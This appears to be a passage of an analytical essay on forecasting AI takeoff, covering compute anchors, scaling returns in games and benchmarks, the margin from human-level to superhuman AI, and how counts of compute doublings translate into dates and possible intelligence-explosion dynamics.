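Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) models how quickly AI would advance as it took over more of the economy. Davidson used the model to estimate how long it would take to go from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. For the full 100%, he used a median requirement of 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. That works out to 42 doublings from GPT-3 or 31 from Grok 4, and it falls between Cotra's medium and long horizons. Davidson chose the figure to be in line with Cotra's estimate, so it doesn't independently support hers.

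In a post about the model, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20% level. The 20% level would then take about 10^32 FLOP and come 13 doublings earlier. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson calls the requirement for full automation highly uncertain. He also assumes that researchers will get there by improving and enlarging present systems, without discovering a new kind of algorithm.

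Cotra lowered her target two years after her report. She had earlier pictured a model that could do almost any job a person can do remotely, but in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, since the resulting systems could help automate everything else. Such a model could be smaller and less efficient than a person at learning new skills. The need for that efficiency had been her main reason for expecting a long horizon. She also raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

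She also gave significant weight to a seventh anchor, "GPT-N", which is roughly a language model scaled up to the size of a brain. Language models have a horizon of about one second, compared with a typical 32 seconds in her short-horizon hypothesis. Cutting the horizon 32-fold removes five doublings, which would put GPT-N near 3 × 10^29 FLOP, or 20 doublings from GPT-3 (arithmetic). Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra did, had used the same figure as his median.

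Readers of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* pointed to the "Chinchilla" results of 2022, which may also have raised the requirement. In those results, the best amount of training data grew in direct proportion to the number of parameters, faster than in Cotra's rule, which used the number of parameters to the power of 0.8. If the two rules agreed at GPT-3's size of 175 billion parameters, the newer one would call for about four times as much data at 3 × 10^14 parameters, or two more doublings. One reader argued instead that a network much smaller than the brain might do as well, because a model can see far more data than a brain does in one lifetime.

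### Does biology say anything about designed systems?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole method in 2021. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing a mind needs given that knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the first from a graph, but they know very little about the other two. The amount of computing biology used is what one particular process needed, and a good designer might need a small fraction of it.

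Yudkowsky had reasons to think the fraction would be small. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things at once, while a chip can carry out billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not generally true, so some tasks that take a brain a huge number of operations should take a chip far fewer. Yudkowsky also noted that the brain uses something like half a million times as much energy as physics requires for its computing. This doesn't tell us how many operations a better design would save, but he offered it as a sign that evolution had not come close to perfecting the brain, and that its "software" was probably wasteful too.

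The history of these estimates partly supports Yudkowsky. Computers passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power without matching the brain's abilities, as we would expect if the missing input were knowledge. Cotra's framework treats new knowledge only as a gradual fall in the computing required. Yudkowsky expected a more sudden change, closer to the invention of the aeroplane, which nobody could build in 1900 at any price but many people could build in 1920.

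Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest use of the anchors. He thought some conclusions would hold even if many of the detailed estimates were wrong. AI models would probably reach a size comparable to the brain within a decade or so, and if the trends continued, even the extreme amounts of computing in the long-horizon and evolution anchors would probably become affordable this century. Yudkowsky's argument does little to weaken this version, because the higher anchors can still serve as rough upper limits if a designed system needs less computing than biology used.

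By 2026 Alexander thought Cotra had been closer on the method and Yudkowsky on the timing. The new paradigm had not appeared. AI had improved mostly because companies built larger data centres, and the gains from better algorithms had come steadily enough to measure as multiples of computing. But Yudkowsky had also argued that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, people would probably find something faster first. His expectation of an earlier date now looks better than Cotra's original forecast, although the faster progress came from deep learning itself.

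### The anchors and the systems of 2025 and 2026

The lifetime anchor is now the hardest to defend. Grok 4's training used 500 times the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime. Allowing for better algorithms at the rate above, that is equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, roughly ten times Cotra's adjusted median (arithmetic). Neither Grok 4 nor any system since has brought a tenfold rise in economic growth. This does not strictly refute Cotra's hypothesis, which had a long tail of higher values, but anyone who still holds it has to explain why the extra computing was not enough.

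The GPT-N anchor can now be tested. On the same assumptions, Grok 4 was within two doublings of 3 × 10^29. According to the data Alexander cites, effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so the largest models of 2026 have probably passed that level. Cotra's lower bar for such a model was automating most of AI research. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she put the chance of fully automating AI research by the end of the year at about 10%.

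For the three neural network anchors, the best evidence comes from METR, a research organisation where Cotra now works. METR measures how long tasks take human experts and estimates the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the estimate was about 12 hours on software tasks. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. Still, of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time.

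Alexander takes such results to rule out the short-horizon anchor, because AI models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are not yet human-level. But this confuses the length of the tasks a finished model can do, which METR measures, with Cotra's horizon, which is the amount of experience that goes into each data point during training. Today's models learned much of what they know by predicting the next word, which has a horizon of about a second, yet they can do work that takes a person hours.

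That makes the longer horizons look less necessary. They may still be needed, because developers now also train models with rewards for finishing longer tasks, and they seldom publish how much of the training this takes up. Whether the short-horizon anchor is right also remains open, because Grok 4 was, in 2020 terms, about 6 doublings below the anchor's median of 10^31.

Cotra raises another problem with the long-horizon anchor in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, arguing that very few tasks inherently take a year. One person has to debug a program in a single sitting, but teams routinely split a year's work into pieces that take a few weeks. If AI systems can do the same, they may never need training on year-long episodes. She doubts this will work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well enough for people who can't see the whole might itself take two months. A mathematician's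 year of work on one conjecture may also be an exception.

Nobody has tested the genome anchor, because nobody has built a transformative model with so few parameters. If long-horizon training turns out to be unnecessary, the anchor will also no longer be useful for estimating how much of that training a network needs.

The evolution anchor is untested as well, and no training run has come close to it. Cotra puts evolution's computing at 10^25 operations a second, so Grok 4's training used about as much as 50 seconds of evolution (arithmetic). Grok 4 can write working software after so little computing, which is strong evidence that training does not have to repeat evolution's work step by step. Someone could still argue that the last abilities a transformative system needs will take far more computing than those AI has gained so far. The evolution anchor is more useful as a high estimate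 for that case than as a forecast.

The medium-horizon anchor has held up best, though mainly because little has happened that could refute it. Alexander found that keeping only this anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes Cotra's forecast. He attributes her late dates mostly to algorithms improving faster than she assumed. If he is right, the error in her dates is not evidence for or against her targets.

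Some forecasters now set the target without using biology. The AI Futures Project uses METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Each new model provides another measurement for this method, but not for estimates based on a brain or a worm. However, METR's software tasks were nearly too easy for the best models by February 2026, so the forecast has to extend the trend well beyond the tasks used to measure it.

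## How many doublings separate human level from superhuman

Most of the targets so far stop at human level. A count for superhuman intelligence has to add a margin, which depends on two quantities:

margin in doublings = gap in ability / ability gained per doubling

Nobody can measure the gap between human and superhuman intelligence, because general intelligence has no unit. Researchers have measured the gain per doubling of computing only for particular skills, and the cleanest results come from board games.

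### What a doubling buys in chess and Hex

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player who leads by d points should collect this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A chess player with a 100-point lead in Elo rating is expected to score 64% against the weaker player. Felten's graph for Princeton CITP shows the ratings of chess programs rising in a nearly straight line from the 1980s to 2018. His follow-up, *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), put the growth at about 50 points a year. He assumed that computing power doubled every 18 months, which works out to about 75 points per doubling of hardware. But he also noted that chess algorithms had improved exponentially at a similar rate, so hardware accounts for only part of the gain. If software supplied as many doublings as hardware did, each doubling of effective compute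 added only about 37 points.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) ran a controlled experiment to measure how computing affects skill at Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using AlphaZero, a DeepMind method that learns a game entirely by playing against itself. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and rated them by playing them against one another, with 1,024 matches per pair. A program that plays perfectly on these boards set the top of the scale.

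On every board, the best ratings stayed flat at first, then climbed by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and levelled off at perfect play. During the climb, each doubling added about 150 points, and a network with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. Jones compared this to a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws also wins two-thirds of the time. After ten doublings, the weaker player in the toy game would win about once in a thousand games (arithmetic). Jones thought the resemblance might be a coincidence. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found scaling similar to that of Hex in Connect Four and Pentago.

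Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, or 2.8 doublings. Going from 3×3 to 9×9 therefore works out to about 17 doublings, even though each doubling added the same number of points on every board. The number of doublings between human and superhuman level depends on how hard the tasks are as well as on how fast ability rises.

### The choice of scale

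Felten took the linear growth in chess ratings as evidence of diminishing returns. Some readers objected that linear growth in Elo represents exponential growth in quality. Felten agreed that one could raise a fixed number to the power of the Elo rating and get a new rating that makes the same predictions but grows exponentially. He still preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone used it in this debate, and they divide human players into classes 200 points wide. Another reader replied that players can only be ranked from worse to better, and that any numbers attached to the ranking are arbitrary.

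A forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing a result instead of a rating. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, had peaked at about 2882. With a 476-point lead, Komodo should score 94% against him. At Felten's rate, that lead takes about 6 doublings of hardware, or 13 if software counts too. At Jones's rate for Hex it works out to 3, so all three figures are well below 20.

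Games also have a ceiling, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Felten cited research by Ken Regan that puts perfect chess at a rating of about 3600. By the Elo formula, a perfect player would score only about 98% against Carlsen at his peak, when he was rated about 720 points lower. Once a program plays perfectly, further doublings would add nothing. Nobody knows whether general intelligence has a similar ceiling, or how far above human level it would be.

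### What a doubling buys in language models

The simplest measure for language models is the share of test questions they answer correctly. Denain (2025) found in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that above 10^24 FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, or roughly 4 points per doubling. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the gain was about 17 points, or roughly 5 per doubling, with much more scatter. The trends leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no estimates of their compute. Test scores also stop at 100%, so they cannot measure how far a model's ability exceeds the hardest question.

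Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this limit by combining easy and hard tests. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fitted them to the formula

score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and α sets how steep the curve is for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On the resulting scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 a year.

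The fit uses no information about computing, so converting it to a gain per doubling requires an assumption about how fast effective compute grows. If it grows about tenfold a year, as in the data Alexander cites, each doubling adds about 0.17. Ho and colleagues also found that capability predicts METR's time horizons fairly well. By their formula, the yearly gain of 0.55 makes the horizon 7.6 times longer, which works out to about 1.8 times longer per doubling of effective compute under the same assumption. The same progress looks linear on the capability scale but nearly proportional to computing when measured by task length.

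The return on a doubling may also have changed. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same method on a different scale. Epoch AI found that the best scores on it had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If effective compute grew tenfold a year in both cases, each doubling added 4.2 points in the first case and 1.8 in the second. Part of the difference probably comes from the extra computing that reasoning models use on each answer, which this measure of compute leaves out. Jones found that computing used for training and for search during play can replace each other in the board game Hex, where ten times as much training reduced the search needed by a factor of about fifteen.

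### The case for a small margin

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, or only two doublings. If two doublings separate an ape from a physicist, a few more might produce something far more intelligent than the physicist.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) used the comparison more cautiously. He thought most of the difference between the two species was almost certainly in the brain's algorithms. If a bigger brain had been enough, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner, because the size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection. He did think the comparison ruled out the possibility that, even with five million years of better algorithms, human intelligence needed a brain a hundred times larger (6.6 doublings). He offered this as evidence against models in which linear gains in intelligence need exponentially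 more hardware.

Yudkowsky's second argument starts from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If extra thinking had brought sharply lower returns, a more efficient brain could have done the same work at a smaller size, and evolution would have shifted the saved energy to other uses. Brains grew instead, so he concludes that better algorithms must have made a larger brain more worthwhile.

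These arguments limit only the hardware part of the margin. Better algorithms could be worth many doublings of effective compute, and we cannot tell how many from the fossil record. Yudkowsky also recognised that difficult childbirth may have kept heads small, so larger brains might have kept helping beyond the factor of four. Differences among people also tell us little about the margin. He noted that the mathematician John von Neumann did not seem to need a brain even twice the average size, which mostly shows that something other than size made him productive.

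The forum post *The Curve of Capability* explains the jump from chimpanzees to humans differently. It argues that each doubling of computing usually yields roughly the same gain, but that this jump was an exception. Chimpanzees already had excellent perception, movement and social reasoning but almost no ability to use symbols, so adding that one ability produced an unusually large gain. The author did not expect AI to repeat this, because researchers were working on all of its abilities at once. That reason looks weaker now that AI is advancing unevenly. If a system is far ahead of people in most respects but held back by one weakness, fixing that weakness could take it past human level with few extra doublings.

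Game programs also suggest that the margin is small. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, trained for perhaps a year in total before it beat players who had spent decades on the game. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that the human range is narrow in absolute terms. Programs below that range all look equally bad, so observers notice little progress until a program enters it, and a small further improvement then takes the program past the best humans. Felten's figures make the crossing look less sudden, because chess programs gained 50 points a year and so took four years to climb each 200-point class.

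Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) uses research on human experts to address the question. On his account, experts build up mental representations, which they use to identify what matters in a situation and simulate what might happen next. People's simulations usually include only about three causal factors, perhaps because working memory is small. An AI system with more memory could include many more.

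Sotala saw no reason for the benefits of intelligence to run out at human level. The brain is limited by factors such as the width of the birth canal, its energy supply and the speed of its signals, which are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be. He also cited a long-running study of gifted young people in the United States. Among those in the top 1% of ability, 3.8% of the lowest quarter and 7.5% of the highest quarter had earned a patent, as had 19% of a group selected at one in 10,000. The figure for the general population was about 1%. More ability still seems to help near the top of the human range, but these people all had human brains, so the study doesn't show how much computing it would take to go beyond human level.

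### The case for a large margin

The opposing case starts from the same steady returns. If ability grows with the logarithm of computing, each further step takes twice as much computing as the last. Yudkowsky described an extreme version, the "intelligence fizzle", which he did not believe. In this scenario people could build an artificial von Neumann, but the easy discoveries would be gone, and millions of copies would accomplish only logarithmically more than one.

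Some problems are harder still, such as simulating molecules. Gwern quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who pointed out that chemists still struggle with this despite having trillions of times more computing per dollar than in the 1950s. Even the fastest and least accurate methods need four times as much computing when the problem doubles in size. With 30 doublings of computing, such a method could handle a problem about 33,000 times larger. But if each added element doubles the computing a problem needs, 30 doublings would allow only 30 more elements, and 100 doublings only 100 more. If superhuman intelligence depended on solving much larger problems of this second kind exactly, the number of doublings needed could easily be near 100.

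Gwern argues that theorems about computational difficulty probably don't prevent machines from surpassing people. These theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but a good answer in an ordinary case is often enough. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Exact solutions generally become impractical as the number of cities grows, but researchers have solved cases with up to 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Programs also beat people at chess and Go, which are hard in the same theoretical sense.

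Small improvements can also have large effects when agents compete. Komodo's 94% score against Carlsen would become a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. Gwern makes the same point about animals. He gives figures of 71 million neurons for a mouse, 760 million for a cat and 86 billion for a human, so a cat is 3.4 doublings above a mouse and a human is 6.8 above a cat. He doubts that intelligence rises in proportion to these numbers, yet the step from cat to human was enough for humans to remake the planet. But elephants have three times as many neurons as people, so neuron count alone is not a reliable guide to intelligence.

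This is a reply to the claim that superhuman AI could be only slightly more effective than people. It gives no number for the margin, and Gwern says any limit based on computing would need a much more detailed analysis, linking computing to performance on many tasks and then to real-world results.

Prediction may be a harder obstacle to overcome. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argued that uncertainty builds up as one looks further ahead, until more computing no longer helps. Sotala accepted that such limits exist but doubted that people are close to them. In a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best participants were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. At least some of them spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, so Sotala thought they probably had not considered vastly more factors. This is good evidence that most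 people could predict better, but weaker evidence about the effect of more computing, since the best forecasters had much the same brains as everyone else.

Kurzweil's billionfold gain, about 30 doublings, is the largest margin with a definite figure, though it measures social change more than the intelligence of any one system. If each doubling adds little ability, a margin that large is less extravagant than it sounds. At 37 Elo points per doubling of effective compute, 30 doublings would add about 1,100 points, or five to six chess rating classes.

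### A worked example: 17 doublings

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a figure between these extremes in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He estimates that going from AI at the level of expert researchers to "vastly superhuman" AI would take five or more orders of magnitude of effective compute. Five orders of magnitude are about 17 doublings. He expects them to come mainly from better algorithms, and compares them to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he describes as going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student.

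Aschenbrenner's figure is his estimate of ten years of algorithmic progress at half an order of magnitude a year, which he thinks automated researchers could make in one year. He did not derive it from what superhuman intelligence requires, but he judges that a system improved by that much would be vastly smarter than people. The comparison with GPT-4 supports this judgment only if a doubling improves a system as much above human level as it did below.

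The capability scale of Ho and colleagues gives a rough check. Scores rise by 0.55 with each tenfold increase in effective compute, so five such increases would add 2.75, about 2.6 times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Under their formula for time horizons, a system could then do tasks about 25,000 times longer, going from tasks that take a person 40 hours to ones that take about 500 working years. This extrapolates the trend far beyond the data. Even this result would not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence unless the quality of the system's thinking also improved, because a large organisation can do 500 years of work and his definition excludes organisations.

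The full count is the number of doublings needed to reach human level plus the margin from there to superhuman. For human level, the table uses three of Cotra's targets, counted from Grok 4 in July 2025 and reduced by the roughly 8 doublings gained from better algorithms since 2020. For the margin, it uses Aschenbrenner's 17 doublings, Kurzweil's 30, and 4 as a reading of Bostrom's "few more". The totals are simple sums that treat each margin as effective compute, although Bostrom meant hardware speed and Kurzweil meant the world's yearly production.

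| Human-level target | Doublings to human level | With a margin of 4 | With a margin of 17 | With a margin of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon network | 6 | 10 | 23 | 36 |
| Medium-horizon network | 18 | 22 | 35 | 48 |
| Evolution | 40 | 44 | 57 | 70 |

Moving from the smallest margin to the largest adds 26 doublings, compared with 34 between the lowest and highest targets. Much of the disagreement about superhuman intelligence would therefore remain even if everyone agreed on how much computing human-level AI needs.

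### Why mathematics and coding do not settle the margin

Mathematics and programming, the fields where AI does best, are unusual because a computer can often check the answer. Developers can let a model attempt a problem many times and reward the attempts that succeed. So even if a model went from matching good mathematicians to beating all of them after a few doublings, the general margin could still be large.

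Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures of AI ability. It found strong evidence of a speedup on three, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. All three focus heavily on mathematics and programming. The fourth, WeirdML, allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The paper found no speedup there, perhaps because developers had not trained models for such conditions. But it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

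Human experts show a similar divide. Sotala cites a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which found that mathematicians, chess masters and weather forecasters perform well, while stockbrokers, intelligence analysts and clinical psychologists perform poorly. The first group mostly repeat similar tasks and soon learn whether they were right, whereas an intelligence analyst may never find out. More computing cannot supply that feedback, so in such fields AI may need many more doublings, or may have to wait for events to show whether it was right.

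A single capability score can hide this kind of unevenness. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than their overall capability predicted, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

Success in one field might make others easier. Sotala suggested that an AI with superhuman mathematical ability could design better software for itself and learn social skills from the vast number of human conversations online. But superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, has to exceed the best people in practically every field, so the fields where AI improves most slowly largely determine how many doublings separate it from human level.

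## Turning a count into dates

To turn a count of doublings into a date, a forecaster divides it by the number of doublings expected each year:

years = number of doublings / log2(yearly growth factor)

A quantity that grows fivefold every year doubles log2(5), or 2.32, times a year, so 20 doublings take 8.6 years. The growth factor is hard to choose because it combines several trends that have different causes and may not last equally long.

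### What makes up the growth rate

Training compute has three factors, and effective compute adds a fourth:

effective compute = number of chips × operations a second per chip × seconds of training × algorithmic gain

The second factor is the speed a chip reaches during training, which is below its advertised peak. Training compute is the product of the three factors, so their yearly growth multiplies and their doublings add. For example, if a developer each year used 2.5 times as many chips, each 1.6 times as fast, and trained for 1.25 times as long, training compute would grow fivefold a year. The three factors would contribute 1.32, 0.68 and 0.32 doublings. If better algorithms also cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year, or 3.9 doublings.

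Epoch AI puts the growth in training compute for leading models at about fivefold a year. The 10.7 doublings between GPT-3 in 2020 and Grok 4 in 2025 work out to a little over fourfold a year.

Not all of these factors can keep growing for long. If three-month training runs became a quarter longer every year, within a decade they would take more than two years, and newer algorithms would make a model out of date before its training finished. If runs stopped getting longer, the fivefold annual growth in the example would fall to fourfold, or two doublings a year.

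### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much computing an older and a newer system need to reach the same result. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects several such measurements, and every row of this table except the last comes from it. The yearly gains are calculated from the doubling times, except in the last row, where the doubling time is calculated from the yearly gain.

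| What the researchers measured | Efficiency doubles every | Gain in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7x |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 8 months | 2.8x |
| Training translation systems | 4 to 6 months | 4x to 8x |
| Cost of running language models, from late 2021 | 3.6 months | 10x |
| Training compute needed to catch up with earlier models | 2 months | 60x |

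The last figure is from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025).

These figures differ mainly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's language-model estimate of 8 months covers only the basic training of a model. Its 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or 1.8x to 5.3x a year. The estimate leaves out later improvements such as fine-tuning a model for particular work or connecting it to tools. According to Forethought, one such improvement often improves performance in a particular field as much as five times the training compute would, and occasionally as much as a hundred times would.

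The running-cost figure is biased in the other direction because it is based on what customers pay, which also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought uses a figure in between, with a doubling time of about six months, or a fourfold increase each year.

Scher's figure is so high because it concerns models that match the ability of earlier models. A developer who is catching up knows the goal is possible and can train on better data, including the answers of stronger models. The figure therefore shows how quickly others can follow the leading systems. A forecast of superhuman intelligence depends on how quickly the leaders themselves advance, and they have no stronger system to copy, so threefold is the safer assumption.

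Trends measured over short periods can also mislead. In OpenAI's work on the game Dota, training efficiency doubled every 25 days. Had that pace continued for a year, efficiency would have risen about 25,000-fold.

All these measurements miss entirely new abilities, because no older system had them to compare against. Forethought thinks such abilities have mattered more to AI's usefulness than efficiency has.

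### Counting the same gain twice

Adding Moore's law to the growth of training compute counts the same gain twice, because the fivefold rate already includes faster chips. An extra half a doubling a year for Moore's law would shorten the time for 100 doublings from 43 years to 35, even though computing would grow no faster. Price-performance can also be counted twice. Spending multiplied by computing per dollar gives the total computing bought, so a forecaster who uses those two figures should not also multiply by chip speed.

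Cotra stated her targets for the algorithms of 2020. One can account for later improvements either by lowering the target or by keeping it fixed and counting effective compute, but doing both for the same years counts the gain twice. The totals at the end of the last section already include about 8 doublings from better algorithms up to July 2025, so the growth rate should include only later gains.

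The part of an efficiency gain that a developer uses to shorten training also can't make the model more capable. In Forethought's example, algorithms become 30 times as efficient, and the developer uses the gain to cut training time to a third and make the model's effective training ten times larger. Of the gain's 4.9 doublings, only 3.3 make the model more capable.

The fourth kind of double counting is harder to detect. Every measurement in the table comes from a period when computing power was growing, and researchers use that power to test new algorithms. Forethought also points out that some algorithms may be useful only at a scale nobody had tried before. Hardware growth may therefore have caused part of the algorithmic gain. Multiplying the two gains is reasonable while both continue, but a forecaster who expects hardware growth to stop cannot assume that algorithms will keep improving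 threefold a year.

### Dates at a constant rate

The table converts the two ends of the range into years (arithmetic).

| Growth rate | Doublings a year | 20 doublings | 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doubling every two years | 0.5 | 40 years | 200 years |
| Training compute, 5x a year | 2.3 | 8.6 years | 43 years |
| Effective compute, with algorithms improving 3x a year | 3.9 | 5.1 years | 26 years |
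| Effective compute, with algorithms improving 60x a year | 8.2 | 2.4 years | 12 years |

The last row assumes that Scher's catch-up rate also applies to the leading models. Alexander's figure of tenfold growth a year in effective compute, used earlier, gives 6 years for 20 doublings and 30 years for 100.

The faster computing grows, the less an error in the target matters. At 15-fold growth a year, setting the target a thousand times too low would make the forecast only about two and a half years too early. Choosing the wrong growth rate causes a larger error, since every date in the first row is nearly eight times as far away as the corresponding date in the third.

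The totals in the last section ran from 10 to 70 doublings of effective compute, counted from Grok 4 in July 2025. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 3.9 doublings, 10 doublings would take until early 2028 and 70 until mid-2043. The medium-horizon target, which is 35 doublings including Aschenbrenner's margin, would be reached in mid-2034.

All these dates assume that computing keeps doubling at a constant rate. That is a modest assumption for 20 doublings but a large one for 100, which would take 25 years or more. Electricity supplies and funding may not support growth for that long, and growth in any one technology eventually levels off. The rate could also rise if AI systems take over the research that produces the doublings.

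### When each doubling comes sooner

In 2012 Hutter quoted a short argument of this kind that Yudkowsky had written in 1996, and called the idea behind it the most compelling argument for a singularity. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years because researchers need two years of work to double it. Once the researchers are AI systems, they run on the computers they improve. The first doubling after they reach human level takes two years. They then think twice as fast and do the next two years of work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

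2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

The series has infinitely many terms, but they add up to four years. After n doublings, 4 × (1 − 1/2^n) years have passed. The tenth doubling ends about a day and a half before the four years are up, and the twentieth about two minutes before. The next eighty doublings all fit into those last two minutes. If the argument were right, the date would hardly depend on whether 20 or 100 doublings were needed.

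Hutter remarked that Moore's law would then predict its own breakdown, through acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect. He did not take the infinite ending literally, because physics probably rules it out. But he thought today's computers were so far from the physical limits that even a process that stopped there would change the world almost beyond recognition. It might also stop much earlier, in which case he expected something closer to the changes in growth that Hanson finds in economic history, where the time for the economy to double fell from 250,000 years before farming to 900 years with farming and 15 years with industry. In Hanson's next step, the economy would double every month or even every week, which is extremely fast but still finite.

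The weakest assumption in the series is that research consists only of thinking. Someone also has to manufacture each faster chip, and factories don't speed up just because chip designers work faster. Another assumption is that the hundredth doubling takes no more work than the first.

Hutter distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence, and the series describes only speed. If a simulated society and everything around it ran twice as fast, its members would notice no difference, but an outside observer would see them finish the same work in half the time. Many such doublings would produce what Bostrom called weak superintelligence, but not necessarily better ideas.

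### How much research each doubling takes

Whether doublings would speed up depends on how much harder each one is than the last. Forethought measures this with r, the number of times AI software doubles each time the total research done on it doubles. "Software" here means everything apart from the chips, including algorithms, data and training methods. It has doubled when the same hardware can do twice as much useful thinking, for example by running twice as many AI researchers.

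Forethought explains r with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to reach it. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

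Suppose instead that each doubling requires only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The first doubling still takes two months, but the second takes one and a half months and the third just over one. These times again add up to a finite total, eight months.

The dividing line is a doubling that takes exactly twice as much research as the one before, which corresponds to r = 1. The workforce has also doubled, so the time stays the same. In general, each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, and twice as many researchers do it, which gives

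time for next doubling / time for last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2

When r is above 1, this ratio is below 1 and progress accelerates. Yudkowsky's series, in which every doubling takes half as long as the last, is the limit as r approaches infinity.

The next table shows how long 20 and 100 doublings of software would take on fixed hardware, according to the formula, if r never changed. The first doubling takes one month, as in one of Forethought's examples.

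| r | Each doubling compared with the last | 20 doublings | 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | about 87,000 years | about 10^29 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | about 91 years | about 2 trillion years |
| 1 | the same | 20 months | 8.3 years |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times as long | 5.5 months | 5.6 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 3.4 months | 3.4 months |

In reality, r could not stay constant for 100 doublings, because software on fixed hardware must eventually reach a limit, where r would be zero. But the table shows how much depends on r, which nobody knows well. Even below the dividing line, progress can be fast at first. With r at 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in the first year.

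Forethought's estimates of r mostly rest on work by Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with the growing number of researchers in each field. The central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The others are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought judges that improvements these figures leave out, such as better use of a model after training, could double r, and that new capabilities could double it again. This leads to a best guess between 1 and 4.

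Those upward adjustments are judgements, and computing was growing throughout the historical data, which is a strong reason to adjust downwards. Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. In the table above, 20 doublings take 87,000 years at the low end of that range and three and a half months at the high end, so the evidence does not settle whether software alone would take off.

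Forethought offers several ways around a shortage of hardware. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs, and researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. Training time is another obstacle because new models have often taken months to train. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run, but it is unclear whether they could shorten it enough. The supply of hardware would probably keep growing as well, which makes acceleration somewhat more likely than these estimates imply.

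### Arguments against runaway growth

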